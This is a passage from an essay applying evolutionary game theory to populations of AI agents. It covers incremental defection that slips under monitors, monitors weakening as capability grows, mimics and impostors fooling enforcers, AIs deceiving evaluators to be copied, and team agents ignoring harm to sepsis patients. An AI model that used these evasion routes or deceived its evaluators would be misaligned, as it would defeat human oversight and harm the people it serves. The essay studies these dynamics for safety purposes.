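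*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that the smallest penalty that makes an agent report its type truthfully equals the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. The required penalty grows without limit as detection becomes rarer, so any fixed penalty eventually fails. An AI variant also can't lose more than all its resources, so no penalty on the variant is enough once the required amount exceeds them. Fining the developer too can help, if the developer then copies the variant less.

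The same paper finds that the hardest agents to deter are those with the highest gain relative to their chance of being caught, who may not be the ones with the highest gain overall. Suppose aligned agents give 20% of their output, and monitors take half the output of any agent they catch. A variant that gives nothing gains 20%, but monitors catch it 60% of the time, so it loses 30% on average and dies out. A variant that gives 15% gains only 5%, but monitors catch it just 8% of the time because the shortfall is small, so it loses 4% on average and spreads.

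Mohseni's formula compares agents that give the full share with agents that give nothing, so it misses this second variant. If giving 15% becomes normal, a variant that gives 10% may then invade. Service to humans could fall in small steps this way, even though monitors would have stopped any agent that tried to withdraw it all at once. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* describes a related tactic, spreading a fake over several channels, which can work better than concentrating it in one if the chance of detection depends on the fake's size.

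### Monitoring more capable agents

So far, the chance of detection has not depended on the agents' capability, but more capable agents may be harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

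Mohseni builds such a decline into a simulation, in which the chance of detection is

q = 0.9a/(1 + κ/10)

The AI's capability, κ, rises from 1 to 1,000. If every agent acted as a monitor, detection would fall from 82% at κ = 1 to 45% at κ = 10 and 8% at κ = 100. With h = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, misaligned agents could invade once κ passed 12.5. Doubling the penalty would raise this threshold only to 35.

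The simulation contains five variants, ranging from no alignment to almost perfect alignment. The two most aligned variants start with 80% of the population and do all the monitoring, and the least aligned one starts with 1%. A caught agent loses half its resources. Each variant bargains separately with the humans it deals with, while AI grows more capable, more independent of humans and stronger in bargaining. Mohseni measures progress along this path from 0 to 1 and records when average human welfare falls below its level before AI:

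| Selection among variants | Point on the path | AI capability (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | about 180 |
| Slow | 0.68 | about 110 |
| Medium | 0.49 | about 30 |
| Fast | 0.29 | about 7 |

Human welfare falls below the old level even without selection, because AI stops needing humans and can bargain harder. Selection makes the fall come earlier. It comes earlier still if there are no penalties, and later if capability doesn't reduce detection. The path isn't tied to dates, and Mohseni chose the detection formula and selection speeds for illustration, so the numbers are not forecasts.

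The formula also leaves out improvements in monitoring. If monitors improved as fast as the agents they watch, detection might not fall at all. But monitors that can keep up with very capable AI may have to be AI systems themselves. Humans would then have to keep those systems aligned and make sure that a change that made the agents misaligned didn't also affect their monitors.

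## Who punishes the agents that stop punishing?

When agents police one another, an agent can follow every other rule and still leave the policing to the rest. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, let a *punisher* be an agent that cooperates and then pays 0.5 to fine each defector it meets 2. A *second-order free rider* cooperates but never fines anyone. The payoffs to the type on the left are:

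| | against a punisher | against a second-order free rider | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Second-order free rider | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Punishers keep defectors out, because a defector among them earns 1 while the punishers earn 2. But second-order free riders do as well as punishers when there are no defectors, and better when there are some. If a share m of the population punishes and the rest are second-order free riders, a rare defector earns 3 − 2m, so defectors can spread once fewer than half the agents punish.

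Enforcement may take a long time to decay this far. If mutation keeps defectors at 1% of the population, second-order free riders earn only 0.005 more per meeting than punishers. Starting from one free rider for every 99 punishers, they take about 920 units of time to become as numerous as punishers, compared with 4.6 for defectors among unconditional cooperators. Average payoffs rise slightly in the meantime because agents impose fewer fines.

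Fining the second-order free riders as well only moves the problem up a level, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors*. Imposing these fines also lowers an agent's payoff, so agents that fine defectors but spare second-order free riders do better than agents that fine both.

### "Or anything else"

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, avoided a highest level of punishment by modeling "moralists". Moralists cooperate, and they punish defectors, anyone who fails to punish a defector, anyone who fails to punish such a non-punisher, and so on. With the fines used above, a moralist that lets a defector go saves 0.5 but loses 2 to each moralist that saw it. Once moralists are common, neither defecting nor failing to punish is worthwhile.

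This comparison doesn't depend on the benefit b. An agent complies because complying lowers its payoff by 1 and a fine lowers it by 2, whatever the rule requires. Moralists could therefore enforce a useless or harmful custom just as well as cooperation. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, write that moralistic punishment produces many stable outcomes and reduces non-cooperation only if the punishment is prosocial.

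For AI agents, the "anything else" could be serving humans or refusing to serve them. Moralists don't need any benefit in return, so they can enforce service to humans, which tit-for-tat can't sustain. They could equally enforce a rule against giving humans anything. An aligned mutant in that population would lose whatever it gave to humans and be punished for giving it.

People sometimes punish those who contribute to the common good, as Bryson, Mitchell and Powers note in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*. In a population of defectors that impose a fine of 2 on cooperators, a lone cooperator earns −3 instead of −1, which makes defection harder to dislodge.

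### Moralists played by a language model

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies with eight agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B. In each round, two groups of four ate out and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating, and ordering the premium meal as defecting.

The researchers described one of four strategies to each agent in words. The strategies were the moralist, the punisher, the second-order free rider and the "reluctant cooperator", which defects until someone punishes it and cooperates from then on. After each round, agents compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others. An agent switched strategies with a probability of 73% if the other's payoff was higher by 1, and 50% if their payoffs were equal.

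There were six simulations of ten rounds, one for each combination of two starting mixes and three ways of setting the fine:

| Starting mix | Language model sets the fine | Fine is 3 times the cost of punishing | Fine is 6 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 second-order free rider, 2 reluctant cooperators | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
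| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 second-order free rider, 3 reluctant cooperators | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues take this as preliminary support for Boyd and Richerson's model. The support is weak because they ran each combination only once and used a formula to decide which strategies spread. The language model acted out the strategy it was given, and it always ordered the meal that strategy called for. When the model chose the fines, however, it seems to have set them too low to stop defection.

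Where moralists and punishers both remained, their numbers fluctuated. Once nobody defects, the two types earn the same, so an agent that compares itself with one of the other type switches half the time. A population can lose its moralists this way without any agent earning less.

### Can other mechanisms keep punishment going?

Theorists have proposed many other remedies. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists several and notes that models can solve both free-rider problems at once when some other mechanism already favours cooperation. But many of those mechanisms don't protect service to humans.

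If whole groups compete, group selection may favour groups with enough punishers, because their members cooperate. Richerson and colleagues think that human tribes competed in this way. In one of their examples, the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by defeating the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer won because their marriage customs supported larger tribes, which could field larger forces. Many of the defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes.

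The counterpart for AI would be customers who copy the most productive teams, including their rules about punishment. This would help teams that punish defectors, but not teams that serve humans, which grow more slowly than misaligned teams.

Optional participation gives punishers more chances to take over. Suppose that when an agent declines to play, it and its partner each earn 0.5. Abstainers spread among defectors, who earn nothing from one another. Cooperators then spread among abstainers, because two cooperators earn 2 each when they meet. If these cooperators don't punish, defectors return and the cycle starts again. If they do punish, defectors stay out until second-order free riders make up half the population. The option to abstain therefore lets a population escape universal defection, but it doesn't stop punishment from declining. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* adds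 that cooperators who withdraw to protect themselves from defectors also lose the benefits of cooperation.

The same paper points out that a fine can make a defector start cooperating, which may leave the punisher better off. If a fine of this kind gets a partner to cooperate for nine more rounds, the punisher gives up 0.5 and receives 27. In a large group, though, everyone shares the gain, while only the punisher gives up payoff to impose the fine. Henrich and Boyd cite an earlier finding that private gains can get punishment started but can't make it more than modestly common. Fines also can't make a defector cooperate if its instructions never change.

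With pooled punishment, agents pay in advance into a common fund that fines defectors. Second-order free riders are the agents who haven't paid, so they can be identified even when nobody is defecting. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* considers a fund that punishes non-payers before defectors, which makes sense because the fund can't fine anyone if nobody pays in. A fund can enforce service to humans as easily as cooperation, provided the fine exceeds what a violator saves. But agents have to pay at every meeting, whether or not anyone defects. A contribution of 0.1 per meeting would cost them about twenty times as much as individual punishment does when 1% of agents defect.

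Punishers can also reduce their own losses by waiting for one another. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which individuals first signal that they are willing to punish. They punish only if enough others have signalled, and then share the burden. A few punishers in a population of defectors therefore don't harm themselves by punishing to no effect.

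If agents interact only with their neighbours, defectors may eliminate second-order free riders, the agents that cooperate but don't punish. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* simulated agents on a grid. Defectors did best at first, but cooperators who had formed clusters then did better. Later the punishers and the non-punishing cooperators separated, with defectors between them. The defectors wiped out the non-punishing cooperators but not the punishers, who ended up as a large majority. If fines were high relative to the cost of imposing them, the defectors died out early, and the contest between the two kinds of cooperator then took a very long time to settle.

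Henrich and Boyd's remedy is conformity, a tendency to copy whatever most others do. For conformity to sustain cooperation without punishment, agents would have to give it more than half the weight in their decisions and the rest to copying the most successful agents. Sustaining punishment takes much less weight on conformity, because punishers lose little when the only defections are mistakes. If 1% of attempts to cooperate fail by mistake, and punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by a quarter as much as the defector's, a weight of about 0.25% is enough. Each higher level of punishment needs even less, because agents have to use it less often.

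AI agents that conform to the majority might protect a norm of serving humans in the same way. But they would also protect a norm of ignoring humans once most agents had adopted it.

### The farming game

Chassang's farming game replaces fines with refusal to trade. Half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and beer requires both. Each period, every grower meets a random grower of the other crop, sees its type, and accepts or refuses a trade. If both accept, each gets 1 unit of beer, which it divides between humans and its own expansion. Some farms die each period, and the growers take over the vacant land in proportion to what they spent on expansion. An agent's fitness is therefore the share of output it keeps for expansion multiplied by its chance of completing a trade.

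Each type may have or lack each rule in a list. Rule 0 is to give the share h to humans. Rule 1 is to refuse partners that lack rule 0, rule 2 is to refuse partners that lack rule 1, and so on up to some highest level.

Chassang proves that no population using only these rules can be stable and still serve humans. The argument has four steps:

1. Find the highest rule that any agent in the population has, and consider a mutant that is identical to one of the agents with this rule except that it lacks it.
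2. Nobody refuses the mutant for lacking the rule. That would take a rule one level higher, which no agent has.
3. The mutant accepts every partner that the original agent accepts, and possibly more. It also keeps at least as much of its output.
4. The mutant's fitness is therefore at least as high as the original's, whatever the mix of types. Its numbers never fall relative to the original's, so the population can't return to its starting point.

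Suppose all agents have rules 0, 1 and 2, and give a fifth of their output to humans (h = 0.2). Agents without rule 2 do just as well, so they can spread by drift. Once no agents have rule 2, none of them refuse an agent that lacks rule 1. If a share y of the population has also dropped rule 1, a rare misaligned agent trades only with that share and earns y, while aligned agents earn 0.8. Misaligned agents therefore spread when y exceeds 80%, or 50% if aligned agents give half their output.

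At that point the remaining enforcers don't recover the way tit-for-tat agents might, because an aligned agent that trades with a misaligned one still gets its full unit of beer, while an enforcer that refuses gets nothing. The enforcers therefore decline relative to both types.

The population ends up misaligned, and that state is stable. A mutant that gives a fifth to humans earns 0.8 while the residents earn 1, and a mutant that refuses misaligned partners has almost nobody to trade with.

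### A rule that includes itself

The chain no longer unravels if its last rule also applies to itself. A *norm enforcer* follows all the rules above and also refuses any partner that lacks even one of its rules, including this one. Norm enforcers will therefore refuse a mutant no matter which rule it drops.

If mutants make up a share u of the population, norm enforcers trade only with one another and earn (1 − h)(1 − u). Mutants can trade only with other mutants, so they earn at most u. Norm enforcers do better whenever

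u < (1 − h)/(2 − h)

The limit is 44% if norm enforcers give a fifth of their output and 33% if they give half. A small group of mutants therefore dies out, and Chassang concludes that a population of norm enforcers is stable and keeps serving humans.

Norm enforcers also block the drift that undermines conditional cooperators and tit-for-tat, because they refuse any agent that doesn't enforce the rule, even one that serves humans. But this strictness reduces what humans receive. If 10% of agents give humans their full share but lack the enforcement rules, 18% of meetings pair one of them with a norm enforcer, and humans get nothing from those meetings.

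Henrich and Boyd objected that the infinite chain of punishment in earlier versions of this idea "seems like a mathematical trick", since people probably don't punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on. This objection is weaker for AI agents with written principles, because a norm enforcer can compare its partner's list of rules with its own instead of following an endless chain.

But Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilize "anything else" besides cooperation still applies, because the proof doesn't depend on humans receiving the output. A population that poured away a fifth of its beer, and refused to trade with anyone who didn't enforce this custom, would be just as stable.

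### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that agents can see each other's types. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes many details of the constitution for its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check whether a model applies it to every important decision. Agents could judge partners by their past choices instead, but then an agent that had dropped an enforcement rule would look the same as one that had kept it until it met a violator.

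Agents must also be free to refuse a trade. In the model, an agent that refuses loses only that period's beer. If violators could retaliate, or if owners overruled refusals because they wanted the sale, agents would lose more by enforcing the rules or would stop enforcing them.

Refusal to trade also has to hurt the agent being refused. If a misaligned agent can produce an amount a alone, it can invade when a is greater than 1 − h, because it keeps everything it produces. With h = 0.2, an agent that is more than 80% as productive alone as with a partner can invade despite the norm enforcers. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. He adds that a few companies could supply most of the language models without causing such concentration, as long as the agents built on those models remained separate.

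Misaligned agents could also escape punishment by finding one another. If a rare mutant meets its own type with probability r, it earns about r while norm enforcers earn 1 − h, so it spreads when r exceeds 1 − h. A company could get around the rule without hiding anything by releasing both barley and hops growers, all misaligned, that trade mostly among themselves.

Finally, the proof concerns one small batch of mutants in a very large population. Chassang shows that norm enforcers fare much worse in a finite population where mutation never stops.

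### Teams in which nobody checks

Real agents may fail to enforce a rule even when no variant has gained by dropping it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, every patient whose sepsis the program missed died.

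The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, that would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

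Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task used a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model with a small gap on one task may therefore have a large gap on another.

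To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program, and some that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

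Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, and the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. On the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

The result resembles second-order free riding, but the cause is different. These agents gained nothing by failing to check, and no other agents copied them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that go beyond it can also cause harm. The danger comes from dividing the program among agents without making any of them responsible for the whole.

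Several remedies were unreliable, including group chats, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as *safety lead* worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole program and had permission to change any part of it. Having a lead raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 26 points on average, although the effect was uneven for two of the models. A safety document written by the project manager raised the score by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

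The combination was also the most reliable arrangement on the recommender, but with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. In a separate test in which teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

A safety lead works because someone outside the team creates the role. Henrich and Boyd criticise theories of human cooperation that assume a state or other institution does the punishing, because those theories don't explain the institution. This is less of a problem for AI, because a developer can write the role into every team's instructions. But if teams revise their own instructions and customers copy the cheapest ones, a team that drops its safety lead saves the time the lead spent checking, so teams without leads would spread unless customers noticed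 the difference in safety or other teams refused to work with them.

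## What if defectors can pass for cooperators?

Norm enforcers keep misaligned agents out only because they can see which rules a partner follows. Suppose a rare misaligned agent passes for a norm enforcer with probability d. It completes a fraction d of its trades and keeps everything it produces, so it earns d. Enforcers earn 1 − h, so the misaligned agent invades when d exceeds 1 − h. With h = 0.2, enforcers must recognise more than 20% of impostors to keep them out, and how hard that is depends on what an impostor can fake.

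### The secret handshake

Recognizing each other helps cooperators most when they are rare. A lone unconditional cooperator among defectors dies out because it helps everyone it meets. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Arthur Robson (1990) described a mutant that avoids this by giving a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and cooperating only if its partner gives it too. He called this a *secret handshake*.

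A handshaker helps only partners that give the signal. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 2 against another handshaker and 0 against a defector, while defectors earn 0 against both types. If handshakers make up a share x of the population, they earn 2x on average, so they can spread from any starting share, whereas tit-for-tat needs about 5.6% of the population.

Handshakers are vulnerable to a *mimic*, which gives the signal but defects. Among handshakers it earns 3 while they earn 2, so it spreads just as a defector does among unconditional cooperators. Under the replicator dynamics, mimics that start at 1% of a population of handshakers reach half of it in 4.6 units of time, compared with about 51 for handshakers that start at 1% of a population of defectors. Eventually everyone gives the signal and nobody helps, although a mutant with a new signal could start the process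 again. Robson concluded that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a population can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently.

Mimicry fails in games where the mimic gains nothing by it. Suppose two agents each choose a message format. Each gets 1 point if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if their formats differ. Handshakers use the new format with agents that give their signal and the old one with everybody else. A mimic that gives the signal but uses the old format gets nothing from them, so the new format spreads and stays in use.

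Repeated play also makes mimicry unprofitable. If handshakers play tit-for-tat with partners that give the signal, a mimic does no better than any other permanent defector against tit-for-tat. Robson's argument seemed to him to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated game. That now looks too strong, because indirect invasions can still end cooperation there. The handshake explains how cooperation can start among defectors, but not why it would last.

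### When agents can see what others want

Agents may be able to observe something harder to fake than a signal, such as each other's preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied agents that act on their preferences but multiply according to their payoffs. An agent that likes helping may therefore help even when this lowers its payoff, and selection acts on the preference through the behaviour it causes.

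Researchers found that if agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the donation game means everyone helps. If agents can't observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying payoffs, which in that game means everyone defects.

Suppose the residents like to help anyone who wants to help in return. If preferences are visible, they act as conditional cooperators and don't help a selfish mutant, but if preferences are hidden, the mutant gets their help and spreads. When preferences are only partly visible, residents must recognise the mutant with a probability above c/b to stop it from spreading, which is the same threshold as for reputation.

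Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, both results mostly hold when players almost always or almost never observe each other's preferences. But even a tiny chance of observing preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose a population of defectors contains some mutants who recognise their own kind 1% of the time and help when they do. They earn 0.02 on average from one another and 0 from defectors, so they slowly spread.

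### A market that can almost see

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that near-perfect observation is not enough to keep misaligned machines out of an economy in which machines make more machines, whereas the results above suggest that it should be.

Each firm in the model runs one machine. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, and the machine's software determines how it splits its output between copies of itself and consumption goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, which replaces it, and then makes consumption goods. A misaligned machine makes more copies first. Nobody can edit the software, but a firm can always cut the power.

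Suppose, for example, that H million machines share a fixed supply of electricity and produce 4H/(H + 1) million units of output. Consumption is highest with one million machines, which produce one million replacement machines and one million consumption goods. One unit of electricity is the amount each machine uses in that case.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, each kind of machine can have its own price. Ely and Szentes prove that the market is then efficient, and that some sets of prices also make it stable. Under those prices, a machine that makes 1.5 copies before anything else is worth nothing, and so are its copies. At full power it would earn its owner 0.5 from consumption goods but use electricity worth 1, so the owner leaves it switched off. If all machines sold for the same price, owners would run this one at full power and it would spread.

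If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell for the same amount. The variant gets as much electricity as an efficient machine and multiplies by 1.5 each generation, while efficient machines only replace themselves. A variant that makes even more copies can then do better still. Ely and Szentes show that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines.

In the example, this happens at three million machines. Each gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy, so no mutant can multiply faster than the rest. Consumption is zero, and adding an efficient machine wouldn't raise it, because the machine would use all its output to replace itself and have nothing left for people.

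Even when buyers can observe how many copies the seller's machine made, zero consumption is still the only stable equilibrium if their observations contain any random error, however small.

The reason is that misaligned machines can differ very slightly from efficient ones. A misaligned machine gives itself away only by producing a reading that buyers can distinguish from an efficient machine's. As the misalignment gets smaller, the chance of this falls faster than the advantage in copying does. Suppose, for illustration, that a variant makes a fraction δ more copies than it should, and that buyers identify and scrap a share 10δ² of such machines:

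| Extra copies (δ) | Share scrapped | Growth per generation | Share scrapped with ten times better detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.99 | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.02 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 1.005 | 0.25% | 1.002 |

Better detection stops the variant with 5% extra copies but not the one with 0.5%. Once the smaller variant has taken over, another that deviates slightly further can follow. Detection weakens here because the misalignment is small, so the problem would exist even if the machines never improved. In Mohseni's formula, by contrast, detection weakens as AI becomes more capable. The previous examples gave recognition a fixed probability, so a mutant that deviated only slightly was no harder to recognize.

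An occasional exact count would therefore make a large difference. If buyers learned the true number of copies for a random 5% of machines and scrapped the variants they found, the variant with 0.5% extra copies would shrink by about 4.5% per generation. Reinstalling the original software on a few machines at random would also work, because it undoes small deviations without anyone detecting them. With the weaker detection in the table, doing this on 3% of machines per generation would stop variants of every size. Ely and Szentes exclude both remedies by assuming that errors vary continuously and that people can't modify the software. The second assumption seems too pessimistic while developers keep clean copies of their models.

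Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 blog post about an earlier draft, objects that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That might stop their growth earlier, but the machines could still end up only replacing themselves. The post also proposes a richer set of contracts between humans and machines. These could help with agents that respond to rewards, but the machines in this model follow fixed instructions. The suggestion that mutants may multiply at the expense of other machines is more promising, because owners losing machines would have a reason to look for the cause.

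### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might avoid noisy observation by showing each other the programs that choose their moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term *program equilibrium* for a set of programs that can read each other, where no player can do better by changing only its own program.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that helps if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 2 each, even in a single round. If a player edits its copy to defect, the two programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player earns 0.

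Cooperating only with programs whose code is identical works like a secret handshake that mimics can't give, because a program that behaves differently must contain different code. This rule also prevents the drift that undermines tit-for-tat, since it defects against harmless variants as well as harmful ones. But two companies' programs would defect against each other if they differed by a single character. Theorists have studied more tolerant programs, such as ones that cooperate if they can prove that their partner will.

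Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can judge programs without such proofs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

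They then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Agents had one of three sets of instructions:

- *Payoff maximisers* were to get the highest score they could.
- *Cooperative agents* were to do the same without manipulating, deceiving or harming their opponents, though they could defend themselves.
- *Deceptive agents* were to maximise their score and could mislead their opponents, including through their code.

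The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Each program played a short match, during which it could read the opposing program. The agents then saw the results and wrote new programs, for ten rounds of writing in all.

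Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs between the three types into the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, and which type took over depended on the starting mix.

Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents, and in the Coin Game they lost out to agents that just pursued points. But open code didn't eliminate them either, since a population of deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. These agents were instructed to deceive, but they didn't necessarily always defect. Agents in that game soon settled on simple programs that resembled tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation whatever the agents intended.

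The agents also used the open code less than the theory assumes. Their programs examined the opposing code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards, when the agents mostly adapted to what they had learned from earlier rounds. This may be sensible in a long series against one opponent, but it gives up the main advantage of open code, which is that it lets strangers cooperate in a single meeting.

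These results come from ten runs for each pairing, with one model writing all the programs. The replicator analysis also keeps the payoffs fixed and introduces no new types, so it doesn't test whether any of the populations could resist a better deceiver. Opponents could read each program, but that didn't show them what the model that wrote it would do later. An agent might submit a cooperative program now and replace it later.

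Open code would make the types in the farming game visible. Agents could then support service to humans by refusing partners whose programs kept everything. But the code an agent showed would have to include how it treats humans, and most of what a language model does depends on weights that other agents can't interpret the way they can read code.

### Selection through tests

Developers can't reliably read a model's intentions from its weights, so they decide which models to copy partly based on evaluation results. This favors any trait that improves those results, whether or not it makes the model better.

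*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each AI gets, but they may misjudge the AIs. In one version of the model, an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it.

Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that each AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever makes copies of itself. Locked copies preserve whatever fitness the population has reached, so average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable design could have. Selection therefore maximises both capability and effectiveness at deception, because fitness is the sum of the two and they vary independently.

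Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2. An honest AI with the highest capability has a fitness of 8, and an equally capable deceptive one has 10. If each makes faithful copies of itself, the deceptive line grows about nine times as much over ten generations. If deception could add only 0.1, the deceptive line would still eventually take over the population, but it would take about 56 generations to double its size relative to the honest one.

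The independence assumption matters a great deal. If deception took effort away from useful work, there might be no design that was best at both, and selection would favour whichever compromise scored highest. If evaluators caught and penalised deception often enough, it would lower fitness and selection would remove it. The model also leaves out interactions between AIs and any change in how humans respond to what they see.

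Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though an AI might still find ways to score well without doing what the task was meant to measure. Such criteria would also be hard to write for much of what people want from AI, such as advice that is good for them. Even if average fitness is high, the harm from a vanishingly small share of bad AIs may outweigh the benefits from the rest if a single one can do unlimited harm.

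Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examines what happens when the test is a poor measure. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an effect on test scores and a separate true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, regardless of intent. Even an objective test can therefore select for deceptive beliefs if it measures the wrong thing.

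In the simplest simulations, models inherited beliefs without change, and those with better scores left more copies. On average, 35% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive when scores and true value were unrelated, and none were when the two were perfectly correlated. Yet the average final score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 regardless of the correlation, so a developer who looked only at scores couldn't have told a good test from a useless one.

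Eicher then allowed mutation, which swapped some inherited beliefs for others. Under the strongest selection, this raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96. The true value was slightly below zero and fell a little further as selection became stronger. Mutation produced more variants for selection to act on, but this improved only the scores.

A later set of simulations compared several changes with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation:

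- *Better detection* gradually raised the correlation between scores and true value. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell by 0.10. True value rose by 0.05, which was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
- *Changing tests* targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common. True value fell by 0.06 and scores hardly changed. Eicher suggests that the new questions may have disrupted the population before it could adapt.
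- *Mutation* raised scores by 0.15, more than any other single change.
- *All three together* raised true value by 0.12 and lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with no significant change in scores.

The paper's conclusion says the combination improves all three measures, but its own statistics show no improvement in scores. Keeping scores level is still useful, since developers may abandon a safer method that makes their models look worse.

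The combination probably works because its parts depend on one another. A better test can only choose among the beliefs models already have, and mutation supplies new ones. Without a better test, mutation mostly supplies new ways to score well. This suggests that developers gain most from retraining models when they also improve the evaluations. But the simulation assumes that scores come to track true value more closely, which is the hard part in practice. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so changing the tests may have added little to the other two.

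## How do population size and mutation rate change the answer?

The replicator dynamics assume a population so large that luck averages out. But among a hundred agents, one lost customer or one lucky contract can decide which type another agent copies next, so a type that earns less than the others sometimes takes over. New mutants also keep arriving, and each is another chance for a type to spread by luck.

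The usual model of invasion is the *Moran process*. Each step copies one of N agents, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Without further mutation, all N agents eventually belong to one type. The *fixation probability*, ρ, is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the population. For a neutral mutant, ρ is 1/N because each of the N agents is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

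For other mutants, let f be a mutant's fitness and g a resident's, with a subscript for the number of mutants at the time. Then

1/ρ = 1 + R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N − 1), where R(k) = (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(g_k/f_k)

Wherever g/f is above 1, selection works against the mutants. Even a mutant that is always 10% fitter than the residents takes over a population of 100 only about 9% of the time, because chance usually eliminates it while it has few copies.

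A small population can also change which type is fitter. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which type A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while type B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more than B against either opponent, yet a lone A is less fit than the Bs in any population of fewer than 102 agents, because it can play only Bs, while each B can also play the A and earn 3. With 21 agents or fewer, selection favours B outright.

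### The one-third rule

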